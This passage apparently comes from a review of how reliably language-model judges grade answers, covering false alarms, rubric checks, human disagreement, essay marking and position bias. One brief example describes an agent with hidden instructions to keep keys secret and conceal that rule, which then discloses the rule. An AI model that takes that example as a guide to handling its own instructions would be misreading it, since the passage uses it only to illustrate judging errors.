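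This judge has a balanced accuracy of 87.5% on individual claims. If its user rejects every answer with at least one flag, they will reject 97% of answers with one false claim but also 87% of entirely true ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 55%. Rejecting only answers with two or more flags raises balanced accuracy to about 60%. For 90% of entirely true answers to receive no flags, the judge could flag at most about one true claim in 380.

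The 13% figure depends on false alarms occurring independently. If they cluster in certain answers, such as those on unfamiliar subjects, more of the true answers will pass, but the expected numbers of catches and false alarms will stay the same.

Kumar and colleagues counted false complaints about real answers. In one test, a judge that had the source made 3.36 false complaints per error-free answer, or 2.88 when it had to cite a numbered sentence for each complaint. In another test, giving the judge a plausible but wrong document raised the number from 12.4 to 20.9. These counts are high partly because the researchers ran the judge three times and kept every complaint from all three runs.

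If the three runs were independent, keeping every complaint would raise the false-alarm rate in the 40-claim example from 5% to 14% per claim. Requiring all three runs to agree would lower it to about 0.01%, but the judge would catch only 51% of false claims instead of 80%. But runs of the same judge repeat many of each other's mistakes, so these changes are smaller in practice.

A judge that makes many complaints can also appear better at finding errors than it is. Kumar and colleagues counted the errors a judge found in two ways on RAGTruth, a collection of AI answers in which people marked the errors. When a second model decided whether each complaint identified a marked error, the judge found 65% of the errors without the source and 91% with it. When any complaint that quoted the relevant words counted, it found 95% without the source and 92% with it. Without the source, the judge quoted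 so much of each answer that it covered most of the errors by accident.

False alarms are a problem wherever real failures are rare. MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, monitors its products with language-model judges. Russell (2026) reports in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* that only 0.6% of the judges' flags were correct at first. After MagicSchool required repeated runs to agree on each failure, changed some of the judge models and softened the rubrics, 49% of the flags were correct.

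All 21 judges still caught every case in a synthetic set of egregious failures, but that doesn't show how many subtler failures they now miss. They were checking for problems with safety, tone, teaching value and structure, so their mistakes are not evidence about factual knowledge, although the same arithmetic applies to judging factual accuracy.

### Rubric items in reports and agent records

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, which tests how well judges can read a long text in full and decide whether it meets a single rubric criterion. It contains 1,615 items about research reports, which average 7,100 tokens, and 843 about records of coding agents at work, which average 49,400 tokens.

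The researchers removed criteria that depended on outside information or personal preference, so errors on the remaining items should mostly come from misreading the text or misapplying the criterion, not from missing knowledge. Each column of the table shows balanced accuracy averaged over four categories of criteria.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 94.5% | 90.5% |
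| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.2% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |

The best judges of early 2026 were about as accurate as trained people. The human figures may be slightly too high, because the final labels came from resolving disagreements between the annotators. The small Qwen3.5-9B was within seven points of the best judge on the reports but 18 points behind on the coding records.

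Length is probably one reason for the wider gap, but coding records also contain failed attempts, changes of plan and repairs. A criterion about tool use may require checking every tool call. People also scored four points lower on these records.

A judge can read the relevant passage and still get the verdict wrong. In a simplified example, an agent has hidden instructions never to reveal secret keys and never to mention this rule. When a user asks for a key, the agent refuses and gives the rule as its reason. The criterion is whether the agent avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The judge's verdict is yes because the agent protected the key, but the correct verdict is no because the agent disclosed the rule.

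Peng and colleagues found two main kinds of error. Judges accepted partial evidence as if it met the whole criterion, or they added requirements that the criterion didn't contain. On coding records, GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. Prompting judges to require explicit and complete evidence raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on these records by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Such large changes from wording alone suggest that many of the errors came from how strictly a judge applied the criterion.

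The errors of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16% on reports and 21% on coding records. Peng and colleagues conclude from this that errors depend more on the model than on the item's difficulty, but the judges made so few errors that little overlap would be expected even by chance. If overlap means the number of errors two judges share divided by the number that either made, independent judges with similar accuracy would overlap by about 4% on reports and 7% on coding records. The actual overlap is about three to four times that, so some items must be difficult for all of these judges.

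Many developers save money by asking a judge about several rubric items in one prompt. This had small and mixed effects on accuracy for reports. For coding records, all six judges tested became less accurate once a prompt contained four or five items, often by more than ten points.

Errors add up across rubric items, as they do across claims. If a judge is right 89.4% of the time on each of ten items, and its errors are independent, it gets all ten right only about a third of the time.

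A high score on RuVerBench doesn't show that a judge can tell whether a report is true. A criterion may be that the report gives a particular figure, and the judge can check for the figure without knowing whether it is correct.

Some judges don't have access to all the work they are grading. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) examines three open-source judges on 100 investment-banking tasks, where one criterion may depend on several files. One judge, AutoRubric, reads the record of the agent's actions but cannot open the files the agent produced. If a spreadsheet error doesn't appear in that record, AutoRubric cannot find it, however much it knows about finance.

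### Long explanations rated by people

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested judges on answers to questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations of complex subjects. ChatGPT wrote some of the answers and Reddit users wrote the others. Human raters had scored the answers on several criteria, and the judges tried to match those scores without seeing them.

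In September 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna matched the raters' average, rounded to the nearest level, 71.6% of the time, Gemini 3.8 Flash 67.4% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 65.0%. A baseline that used only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer matched it 68.1% of the time. No judge differed significantly from that baseline.

If raters consistently preferred one kind of author, a judge could match their scores either by recognising the author or by assessing the text, so the result doesn't mean that the judges were merely guessing who wrote each answer. Exact matches are also a coarse measure, because a score one level too high counts the same as one at the wrong end of the scale.

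The raters often disagreed with each other. A single rater matched the rounded average of the others only 55.4% of the time, less often than any of the judges matched the overall average. As with crowd votes, matching such ratings is weak evidence that a judge can find factual errors. The result does not show that the judges lacked knowledge or had difficulty reading. The texts were at most 1,114 words, which is not very long by the standards of 2026.

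### What an expert answer leaves out

As with a missing case in a proof, a judge can notice an omission only if it knows what the answer should have contained.

Suppose a complete answer needs ten points and the judge knows eight of them. If the candidate omits one point at random, the judge can notice the omission at most 80% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because candidates are more likely to omit obscure points, which the judge is also less likely to know.

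A source document can supply knowledge the judge lacks. In *Long-Context Long-Form Question Answering for Legal Domain* (2026), the prompt tells the judge to list the claims in the source that are necessary to answer the question. The judge then checks whether each claim appears in the candidate's answer and marks the answer as partial if any are missing. The judge can therefore find omissions by comparing the two texts, though it still has to decide which claims are necessary.

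A rubric written by experts can also supply this knowledge. Rao and Callison-Burch tested the same three judges on students' chemistry answers that teaching assistants had marked against a checklist. The judges decided whether each answer contained each point on the checklist, and they agreed with the teaching assistants on 76% to 79% of items. On chatbot replies from HealthBench, they agreed with the majority of the human graders on 70% to 80%.

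The chemistry checklist listed what the judges should look for, so most of their disagreements with the teaching assistants probably came from reading the answers differently or applying a different standard. The judges were their companies' cheaper models, and the figures are plain accuracies, which can be inflated when some labels are more common than others.

Experts can disagree about how much an omission matters. In one essay for the Thai bar exam, the candidate reached the right conclusion but didn't cite Section 1023/1, which one examiner considered the decisive provision. That examiner gave the essay 1 point, while two others gave it 7 and 8, according to *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026). The examiner who gave 7 thought the provision was implicit in the reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro each gave 5.5, and a Gemini model gave 6.

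GPT-5.4 Pro's explanation mentioned the missing citation, so a lack of knowledge does not explain its score. It treated the omission as less serious than the strictest examiner did. The judges' scores were close to the examiners' average of 5.3, but no examiner gave a score near 5.3. A study that reported only averages would appear to show good agreement and would conceal the examiners' disagreement over whether an answer can pass without the decisive provision.

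Official answers help a judge notice omissions, but they don't show how much detail is enough. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge with human raters on questions about Korean statutes. The judge, which had the official answers, agreed with the raters 88.3% of the time. In most of the other cases (10.8% of the total), the judge rejected an answer that the raters accepted, often because the answer gave more detail than a brief official one. In the remaining 0.9%, only the judge accepted the answer. These cases included generic answers that left out a required detail, such as the name of the responsible ministry.

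A long answer can look better than it is to a reader without specialist knowledge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears disputes over public contracts. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote more than 3,500 words that included contradictions and invented legal provisions. The expert examiners commented that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully." Another language model's grades differed substantially from theirs. The models date from 2025, and the result doesn't show how much of the difference came from the judge's ignorance of Polish law and how much from its difficulty in reading a long and confused answer.

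## Comparisons that rest on taste or judgment

The three examiners who gave one Thai bar exam essay 1, 7 and 8 points disagreed about how much an omission should count, and no answer key could have settled that. People also ask language-model judges questions that no answer key can settle, such as which of two stories is better, which reply is more helpful or what mark an essay deserves.

When a comparison rests on taste or judgment, the label is an opinion, and a judge's accuracy is how often it agrees with that opinion. The opinion may come from one person, the majority of several raters or a panel of experts, and the same judge can score very differently depending on which is used.

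### The ceiling set by human disagreement

Suppose that most people would prefer one answer in each pair, and that each rater independently reports this majority view 75.5% of the time. Two raters agree if both report it or both depart from it:

0.755² + 0.245² ≈ 0.63

Two raters agree on about 63% of pairs. If the majority view counts as correct, a judge that always gives it makes no mistakes, yet it matches a single rater only 75.5% of the time. A judge can reach higher agreement with the combined verdict of several raters, because their individual departures from the majority view partly cancel out.

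| Label | Agreement of one more rater | Agreement of a judge that always gives the majority view |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 63% | 75.5% |
| Majority of three raters | 68% | 85% |
| Majority of five raters | 70% | 90% |

The middle column shows how comparing a judge with people can mislead. A judge exactly as erratic as a human rater would agree with the majority of three raters 68% of the time, while the raters agree with each other 63% of the time. The judge looks better only because a majority is easier to match than a single rater.

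*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reports that when raters disagree, such pooled labels often make judges appear to match or outperform people. The study tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on code summaries and descriptions of code changes, with a matched human baseline for a fair comparison.

The table assumes that raters are equally likely to agree on every pair. Suppose instead that 26% of pairs are obvious to everyone and people split evenly on the other 74%. Two raters still agree 63% of the time, but now no judge can expect to match a single rater more often than that. An agreement rate of 63% is therefore compatible with any ceiling from 63% to 75.5%.

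### Agreement on MT-Bench

On the first turn of MT-Bench, the human experts agreed with each other 81% of the time, excluding ties. By the same reasoning, a judge that always gave the majority view would match a single expert on 81% to 89% of pairs. The 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested in 2026 matched the human label on 79% to 85%, so the best of them may have had little room to improve.

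The same judges were much further apart on JudgeBench, whose labels are objective. The table shows Cohen's kappa for eight of them.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 | 0.841 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.875 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 0.283 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 | 0.606 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.451 | 0.487 |
| GPT-4o | 0.451 | 0.309 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.392 | 0.271 |
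| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.376 | 0.372 |

All 21 kappas lie between 0.376 and 0.511 on MT-Bench, compared with 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench. Kappa nearly doubled from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 on JudgeBench but barely changed on MT-Bench. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench, ahead of GPT-5.4, but second to last on JudgeBench.

Scores on MT-Bench may be flat because the labels are too noisy for a better judge to score higher, or because newer models have become better at reasoning without becoming better at predicting what people prefer. The level of agreement among the experts suggests that noise is the main cause on this test. Two experts agree only 81% of the time, so the labels can't reveal much that a judge is missing if it already agrees with an expert 85% of the time.

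Ties also affect the ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the human label slightly more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro when the human had picked a winner (85.1% vs. 84.9%), but its kappa was lower (0.484 vs. 0.511). Gemini's higher kappa must therefore come from how the two judges handled ties, which depends partly on how large a difference a judge requires before it picks a winner.

A clearer test of whether judges have a real limit would use pairs on which people mostly agree.

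### Close and distant pairs

People are more likely to agree when one text is much better than the other. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise choices into a ranking, gives each text a strength and relates the gap between two strengths to people's choices:

probability of preferring the stronger text = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

If the gap between two texts is 0, people split evenly. With a gap of 1, 73% prefer the stronger text, and with a gap of 3, 95% do. The highest agreement a judge can reach with a single rater therefore rises with the gap.

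*Pair Difficulty Matters* argues that mistakes on close pairs also do little harm to a ranking. Swapping two essays that are almost equally good hardly changes the result, but a wrong verdict on a pair far apart in quality puts a poor essay above a good one. In the paper's simulations, all the judges agreed with people on 60% of pairs, but those whose errors fell more often on distant pairs produced worse rankings.

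In the paper's next test, six small judges ranked 200 school texts by how easy they were to understand and 200 tenth-grade essays by quality. Each judge saw each pair in both orders. GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict after the swap on 66% of the closest quarter of the school-text pairs and on 96% of the most distant quarter. For the essays, the figures were 62% and 84%.

A judge that often contradicts itself can still produce a good ranking. Gemma 3 4B kept its verdict on only 22% of the school-text pairs and chose whichever text came first in nearly all the rest. Its ranking had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the human one, on a scale where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. GPT-5.4-nano kept its verdict on 78% of the pairs, but its correlation was only slightly higher, at 0.69. A contradictory pair counts as a tie, and these ties made Gemma's ranking less fine-grained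 without pushing texts in the wrong direction.

Across the two sets of texts, a judge's consistency on distant pairs correlated with the accuracy of its ranking at 0.90. Consistency on close pairs correlated with accuracy at 0.25, which was not statistically significant. Both figures are imprecise because they come from 12 data points, two for each judge.

An agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how much the compared texts differed in quality. When a developer compares a very strong model with a very weak one, most pairs differ widely, so a judge with mediocre overall agreement may be good enough. Two versions of the same model produce mostly close pairs, on which even people would disagree.

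### Creative writing

Two 2025 benchmarks tested judges on creative writing, with quite different results. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses stories from a Reddit forum where users write in response to prompts and vote on each other's work. Its test set has 2,480 pairs of stories, and the label for each pair is the story with more votes.

To make the votes more meaningful, the researchers kept only pairs in which both stories had at least 10 votes, the vote counts differed by at least 25%, and the more recent story won, so the winner had not simply had longer to collect votes. They also balanced the pairs so that the longer story won about half the time.

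Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best prompted judge, agreeing with the votes on 73% of pairs. DeepSeek-R1 reached 71%, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini about 70%, and two small open models 58% and 60%. Reward models trained on 43,827 older pairs from the same forum reached 78%. Agreement of at least 78% is therefore possible, so noise in the votes cannot fully explain Claude's 73%.

The reward models may have done better partly because they learned what this forum's users like. The researchers tried six prompts on the judges, and in three they asked which story would get more votes on Reddit, a question about popularity as much as quality.

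The best reward model retained some of its ability on new material. For each of 40 prompts, it picked the best and worst of 64 AI-written stories. Crowd workers preferred the story it had picked as best 57% of the time and the one it had picked as worst 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on these stories. The 57% is a share of individual votes, which has a lower ceiling than agreement with a majority, so it isn't directly comparable with the 78%.

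#### Pairs without obvious flaws

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to build comparisons that rest only on taste. Their WritingPreferenceBench has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts in eight genres, from poetry to advertising. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and the researchers discarded those with serious grammatical errors, factual mistakes or departures from the prompt.

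Trained annotators scored each text from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The benchmark included a pair only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too different. On average, the 14 prompted judges agreed with the labels on 53.9% of pairs. The table shows six of these judges and the best reward model.

| Model | English | Chinese |
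|---|---|---|
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 68.7% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.7% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 (thinking) | 61.0% | 56.0% |
| o4-mini | 56.6% | 43.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.3% | 52.0% |
| o3 (high) | 48.1% | 42.0% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B (reward model) | 81.8% | 73.3% |

Ying and colleagues describe the judges' average score as indistinguishable from chance, but some individual judges did differ from chance. A judge that guessed on 1,200 pairs would nearly always score between 47% and 53%, and the top three in the table scored clearly higher. On the 600 Chinese pairs, o3 scored 42%, which is too low to be guessing. It must have had a consistent preference that conflicted with the annotators', or a preference for one position if the order of the texts wasn't balanced.

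DeepSeek-R1 scored 71% on LitBench but 49% on the English pairs of WritingPreferenceBench, and o4-mini scored 70% and 57%. The scores probably fell because LitBench's stories, written by Reddit users, vary more in quality than WritingPreferenceBench's texts, which were written by strong language models and filtered to remove flawed ones. However, the two tests also used different raters and prompts.

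The annotators' disagreements probably account for some of the low scores. The rule that two of the three annotators must prefer the same text is weaker than it seems, because three people giving random scores from 0 to 3 would satisfy it on 63% of pairs. But the reward model's score of 81.8% shows that most of the English labels were predictable, so the other judges missed something that the annotators consistently responded to.

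It is less certain that the reward model recognised good writing, because it may still have used length to choose between the texts. In the English pairs, the lengths of the preferred texts varied about three times as much as those of the rejected ones.

Ying and colleagues attribute the best reward model's success to its reasoning before scoring. But two similar reward models also reason first and scored only 56.8% and 62.5% in English. The prompted judges that reasoned at length did no better than the others. Some other feature of the best reward model, such as its training, must explain at least part of its lead.

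The paper also reports very large differences between genres, but some of these are based on few pairs. One reward model's score of 18.2% on Chinese poetry appears to be 2 correct verdicts out of 11. The results for English scripts also seem to come from only 23 pairs, but they are more informative because 13 of the 14 prompted judges scored below 50%, which suggests that the judges shared a taste in scripts that differed from the annotators'.

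The claim that larger reward models did no better than small ones depends partly on doubtful figures. A 7-billion-parameter and a 27-billion-parameter reward model have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, so one model's row is probably a copying error.

#### A follow-up in 2026

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, retested 263 of these pairs with newer judges, showing them each pair in both orders. GPT-5.2 agreed with the annotators on 52.7% of the pairs, DeepSeek V4-Flash on 58.4% and GLM-5.1 on 59.1%. The older and smaller Qwen3-32B reached 63.9% with its thinking mode on and 61.6% with it off. With so few pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about six points.

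In the same study, the judges also decided whether the final answers of long reasoning texts were correct. Without a reference, GPT-5.2 was right 71% of the time and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode 46%, although GPT-5.2 was the worse of the two at judging creative writing. Giving the judges a list of criteria for the writing task raised GPT-5.2's accuracy to 57.2% but left the other judges' accuracy about the same or slightly lower.

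Unlike the MT-Bench results, these suggest a real limit in the judges. Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026, so it's unclear whether the limit persists in them.

### The same judges on physics questions and essays

In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) gave the same judges several kinds of physics work to mark. The judges were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1, and the prompts asked for a mark without written reasoning. Only the first three could mark plots, because this requires a model that accepts images.

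The table shows how closely each judge's ranking matched the human ranking when the judge had a marking scale but no reference solution or other guidance.

| Work | Number marked | Rank correlation with human marks |
|---|---|---|
| School exam and textbook questions | 1,151 | 0.72 to 0.85 |
| University exam questions | 771 | 0.61 to 0.69 |
| Scientific plots | 1,400 | 0.84 to 0.91 |
| Sets of five short essays | 55 | −0.01 to 0.15 |

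A judge can try to solve an exam question or check whether a plot has sensible axes, labels and units. The essays covered subjects such as interpretations of quantum mechanics and the debate between the philosophers Thomas Kuhn and Karl Popper. The markers gave each set of essays an overall mark out of 100.

The five human markers hardly agreed with each other on the essays, the only area where the judges seemed to do badly. The average rank correlation between any two markers was 0.054, and their marks differed by 6.84 on average. Marks drawn at random from the distribution of all the human marks would have differed by about 6.9.

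Labels this unreliable would agree only weakly with even a perfect judge. The reported agreement suggests that a marker who knew the true quality of every set would have a correlation of only about 0.4 with the average of the five human marks. A typical human marker would have a correlation of about 0.1 with the average of the other four. The judges' results are close to 0.1, so they ordered the essays about as poorly as a person did.

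Yeadon and colleagues similarly conclude that the essay task itself is a poor way to rank students. With only 55 sets, each correlation also has a margin of error of about 0.26, so the test could easily have missed a modest ability to tell good essays from bad ones.

The results for exam questions and essays probably differed partly because the exam answers varied more in quality. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the exam answers, and many were entirely right or entirely wrong, while most of the essays received marks near 66. Many pairs of exam answers were therefore far apart in quality, and most pairs of essays were close.

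Judges can rank essays when the quality varies more and the human scores are more reliable. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, the six small judges' rankings of the tenth-grade essays had rank correlations of 0.67 to 0.74 with the human ranking, although these judges are weaker models than those in the physics study.

### The right order and the right mark

Ranking matters when choosing the best of several answers or comparing two models, but exams and degrees depend on the mark itself. A judge that gives every essay 14 marks too few still ranks them correctly, though it may fail students who should have passed. Giving every essay the average mark usually keeps the errors small but doesn't show which essay is better.

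Without guidance, the judges gave the physics essays an average mark of 52.4, compared with 66.3 from the human markers. A marking scheme raised the judges' average only to 53.6. When the researchers also showed the judges five sample sets with their human marks, the average rose to 64.0. The average error of the five judges' combined mark fell from 13.4 to 3.2.

From the samples, the judges learned roughly what marks to give, but they did not rank the essays any better. The combined mark's rank correlation with the human marks was 0.09 without guidance and 0.03 with the samples, a difference well within the margin of error.

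The judges with the samples had an error of 3.2 marks. By a rough estimate, giving every set the human average of 66 would have produced a smaller error, about 2.3 marks, because averaging five people's marks removes most of their individual variation and leaves the averages close together. The judges' error is therefore less impressive than it looks next to the 6.84 marks by which two human markers differed.

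### Marking student essays

The OpRaise study, led by the University of Cambridge, covers 761 undergraduate essays from three British universities. According to a Chinese news report on the study (张, 2026, in *AI与人*), Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash placed about half of the essays in the same degree class as the human markers. Agreement ranged from 35% to 65% depending on the instructions, even though some included the full marking criteria and the expected distribution of marks.

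How poor this is depends on how often two human markers would choose the same class. British degree classes are mostly ten marks wide, so a difference of two or three marks can change the class. With marks distributed as in the physics essays, two markers whose marks were unrelated would still choose the same class by chance about 44% of the time.

The judges in OpRaise gave too many middling marks. When a person had given an essay 75, the judges' mark was several points lower on average, and when a person had given 50, it was several points higher. This makes the judges least accurate for the best and worst students.

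A second human marker would also show some of this pull toward the middle, because an extreme mark is partly luck. Suppose the average mark is 62 and two people's marks have a correlation of 0.5. Essays that one of them gave 75 would get about 68.5 on average from the other, and essays given 50 would get about 56. The pull is evidence against the judge only if it is stronger than this.

Judges are too generous in some studies and too harsh in others. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) reports on research in which AI tools typically gave higher marks than people. The judges in the physics study gave much lower marks than people until they saw the samples. A university therefore can't correct a judge by adding or subtracting a standard number of marks, and would have to compare the judge's marks with human marks on its own essays.

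When the OpRaise researchers gave the models the same essay at different times, the marks hardly changed. *The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026) distinguishes this kind of reliability from validity, which is whether a mark measures what it should. Its example is a ten-word spelling test, which all markers would score the same but which shows little about how well a pupil writes. A judge that marked essays mainly on vocabulary and sentence structure could be just as reliable, and the models in OpRaise did tend to reward both.

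## Position, length and formatting

When a judge can't tell which of two answers is correct, features unrelated to correctness can decide its verdict. It may favour the answer it reads first, the longer one, or the one with more headings and bullet points. These preferences matter little when the judge can tell that one answer is clearly better.

### How a small bias decides close pairs

The effect is easiest to see in a model with made-up numbers, which adds position bias to the Bradley–Terry formula:

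probability of choosing the first answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−(gap + bias)))

The gap is how much better the first answer seems to the judge, and it is negative if the first answer seems worse. The table shows how often a judge with a bias of 0.5 picks the better answer.

| Gap in quality | Better answer comes first | Better answer comes second | Average of both orders | Average without bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
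| 3 | 97% | 92% | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 82% | 62% | 72% | 73% |
| 0.2 | 67% | 43% | 55% | 55% |

With a gap of 3, the order hardly matters. With a gap of 0.2, the worse answer usually wins if it comes first.

The averages are almost the same with and without position bias. The judge does badly on close pairs because it can barely tell the answers apart, and the bias mainly determines which of those pairs it gets wrong. The bias is still unfair to a candidate whose answers always appear second.

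How close two answers seem depends on the judge. In the noisy-channel pair, one answer is right and the other is wrong, but they look almost equally good to a judge that can't do the derivation.

If the verdicts in the two orders are independent, this judge contradicts itself on 10% of pairs with a gap of 3 and 53% of pairs with a gap of 0.2. Without its bias of 0.5, the rates would be 9% and 50%, so the contradiction rate alone is a poor measure of position bias. A more useful measure is the share of contradictions in which the judge chooses the first answer both times. Whatever the gap, that share is 73% with the bias and 50% without it.

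*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of nearly the same form to show why a judge has to see both orders. The logarithm of the odds that the judge picks the better answer is gap + bias when that answer comes first, and gap − bias when it comes second. For the closest pair in the table, these values are 0.7 and −0.3. Their average is the gap, 0.2, and half their difference is the bias, 0.5. The 0.7 alone would also be consistent with an unbiased judge and a gap of 0.7.

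Zhang and colleagues tested their method on 1,000 simulated comparisons. When the answers were presented in both orders, the method correctly found almost no bias in one simulated judge and a strong preference for the first answer in another. With only one order, its estimates of the bias remained far from the true value.

### Position bias in recent judges

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that most judges favoured the first answer. In 2026, Norman and colleagues measured position bias in 21 judges by showing them each MT-Bench pair in both orders. They defined the bias as how far the share of verdicts for the first answer was from 0.5. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B.

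The table shows eight of the 17 judges for which the study also published flip rates. The last column shows how well repeated runs on MT-Bench agreed, corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Position bias | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.958 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% | 0.888 |
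| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 0.977 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% | 0.959 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 7.7% | 25.3% | 0.954 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 0.932 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% | 0.988 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 0.992 |

Some of the published bias values seem too large. When a judge picks the same answer before and after the swap, each position gets one vote, so only flips can move the first position's share away from 50%. If a judge declares no ties, its bias can be at most half its flip rate, which is about 0.095 for Qwen 3 8B. The published values for nine of the 17 judges exceed this limit. The values may instead be the difference between the two positions' shares, which would mean that Qwen 3 8B chose its favoured position about 60% of the time rather than 69%. Ties could also have raised some of the values.

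On that reading, nearly all of Qwen 3 8B's flips favoured the same position. MiniMax M2.7 had almost as many flips, but most of them cancelled out because they favoured opposite positions. Its repeated runs were also less consistent. By a rough estimate, two runs in the same order would differ on about 11% of pairs, so more than half of its flips could be random variation unrelated to order.

#### Repeatable verdicts can still be wrong

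Qwen 3 8B had the most repeatable verdicts of the 17 judges and the largest position bias. These are compatible because a judge can favor a position consistently. For example, a judge that always chooses the first answer unless the second seems better by more than 0.5 gives the same verdict each time it sees a pair in the same order, but swapping the order makes it choose the other answer whenever the two seem less than 0.5 apart.

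Repeating a comparison and taking the majority verdict can reduce random variation. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair, and on one reasoning question 56% did. A majority vote needed 11 runs to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time. The 50-run verdict can itself be wrong, however, because repetition does not correct a mistake the judge makes in most runs.

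In many of these pairs, neither answer may have been better. When the judges scored each answer separately, the two sets averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, but the judges often picked a clear winner when they compared the answers in pairs.

Yagubyan also reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 72% of the pairs, but the design makes this doubtful. The order of the answers was random in each run, so if verdicts had been recorded by position, a judge that firmly preferred one answer would have split its verdicts about evenly. But on the median pair, only 4% of verdicts went against the majority. The verdicts were therefore probably recorded by answer, and the 72% may reflect a preference for one set of answers rather than the first position.

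#### Flip rates on harder questions

Across the 17 judges, the average flip rate rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on JudgeBench. The rate roughly tripled for Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more consistent on JudgeBench.

Those two judges also gave the correct verdict on about 95% of JudgeBench pairs. A judge that has worked out which answer is correct sees a large difference between the two answers, and a small position bias can't reverse its verdict. On MT-Bench, where the labels are preferences, some pairs are close for everyone, so being able to solve more problems helps less.

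Position effects also occur when a judge grades one answer at a time. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) points out that a judge choosing a score from a rubric is answering a multiple-choice question. It tested six judges on four datasets and found that the order of the score options affected the judges' choices, as did the order of the criteria when a prompt contained several.

### Easy and hard sets of answers

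In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the quality gap more directly. For each of 650 questions, they collected two sets of six answers, one easy to judge and one hard. Six models of very different strength, from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Llama 3.2 1B, wrote the easy set. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers in the hard set, so these were much closer in quality.

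Thirteen judges compared every pair within each set in both orders. The table shows how often a judge's two verdicts on a pair were inconsistent, including when one was a win and the other a tie.

| Judge | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.5% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
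| People | 14.5% | 33.2% |

As in the illustration, GPT-4o-mini was fairly consistent when the answers differed widely, but on the hard pairs it contradicted itself as often as a judge choosing at random each time. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent on a quarter of the hard pairs. These pairs resemble the samples a judge has to choose from when one model answers a question several times.

A different person judged each order, so the human figures include ordinary disagreement between people as well as any position bias. Some of the hard answers may also have been equally good, in which case an inconsistent verdict isn't a mistake about quality.

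More consistent judges tend to be more accurate. On 599 questions with known labels, Feng and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between judges' inconsistency and their error rates. This correlation is across judges, so it doesn't show that a consistent verdict on a particular pair is correct.

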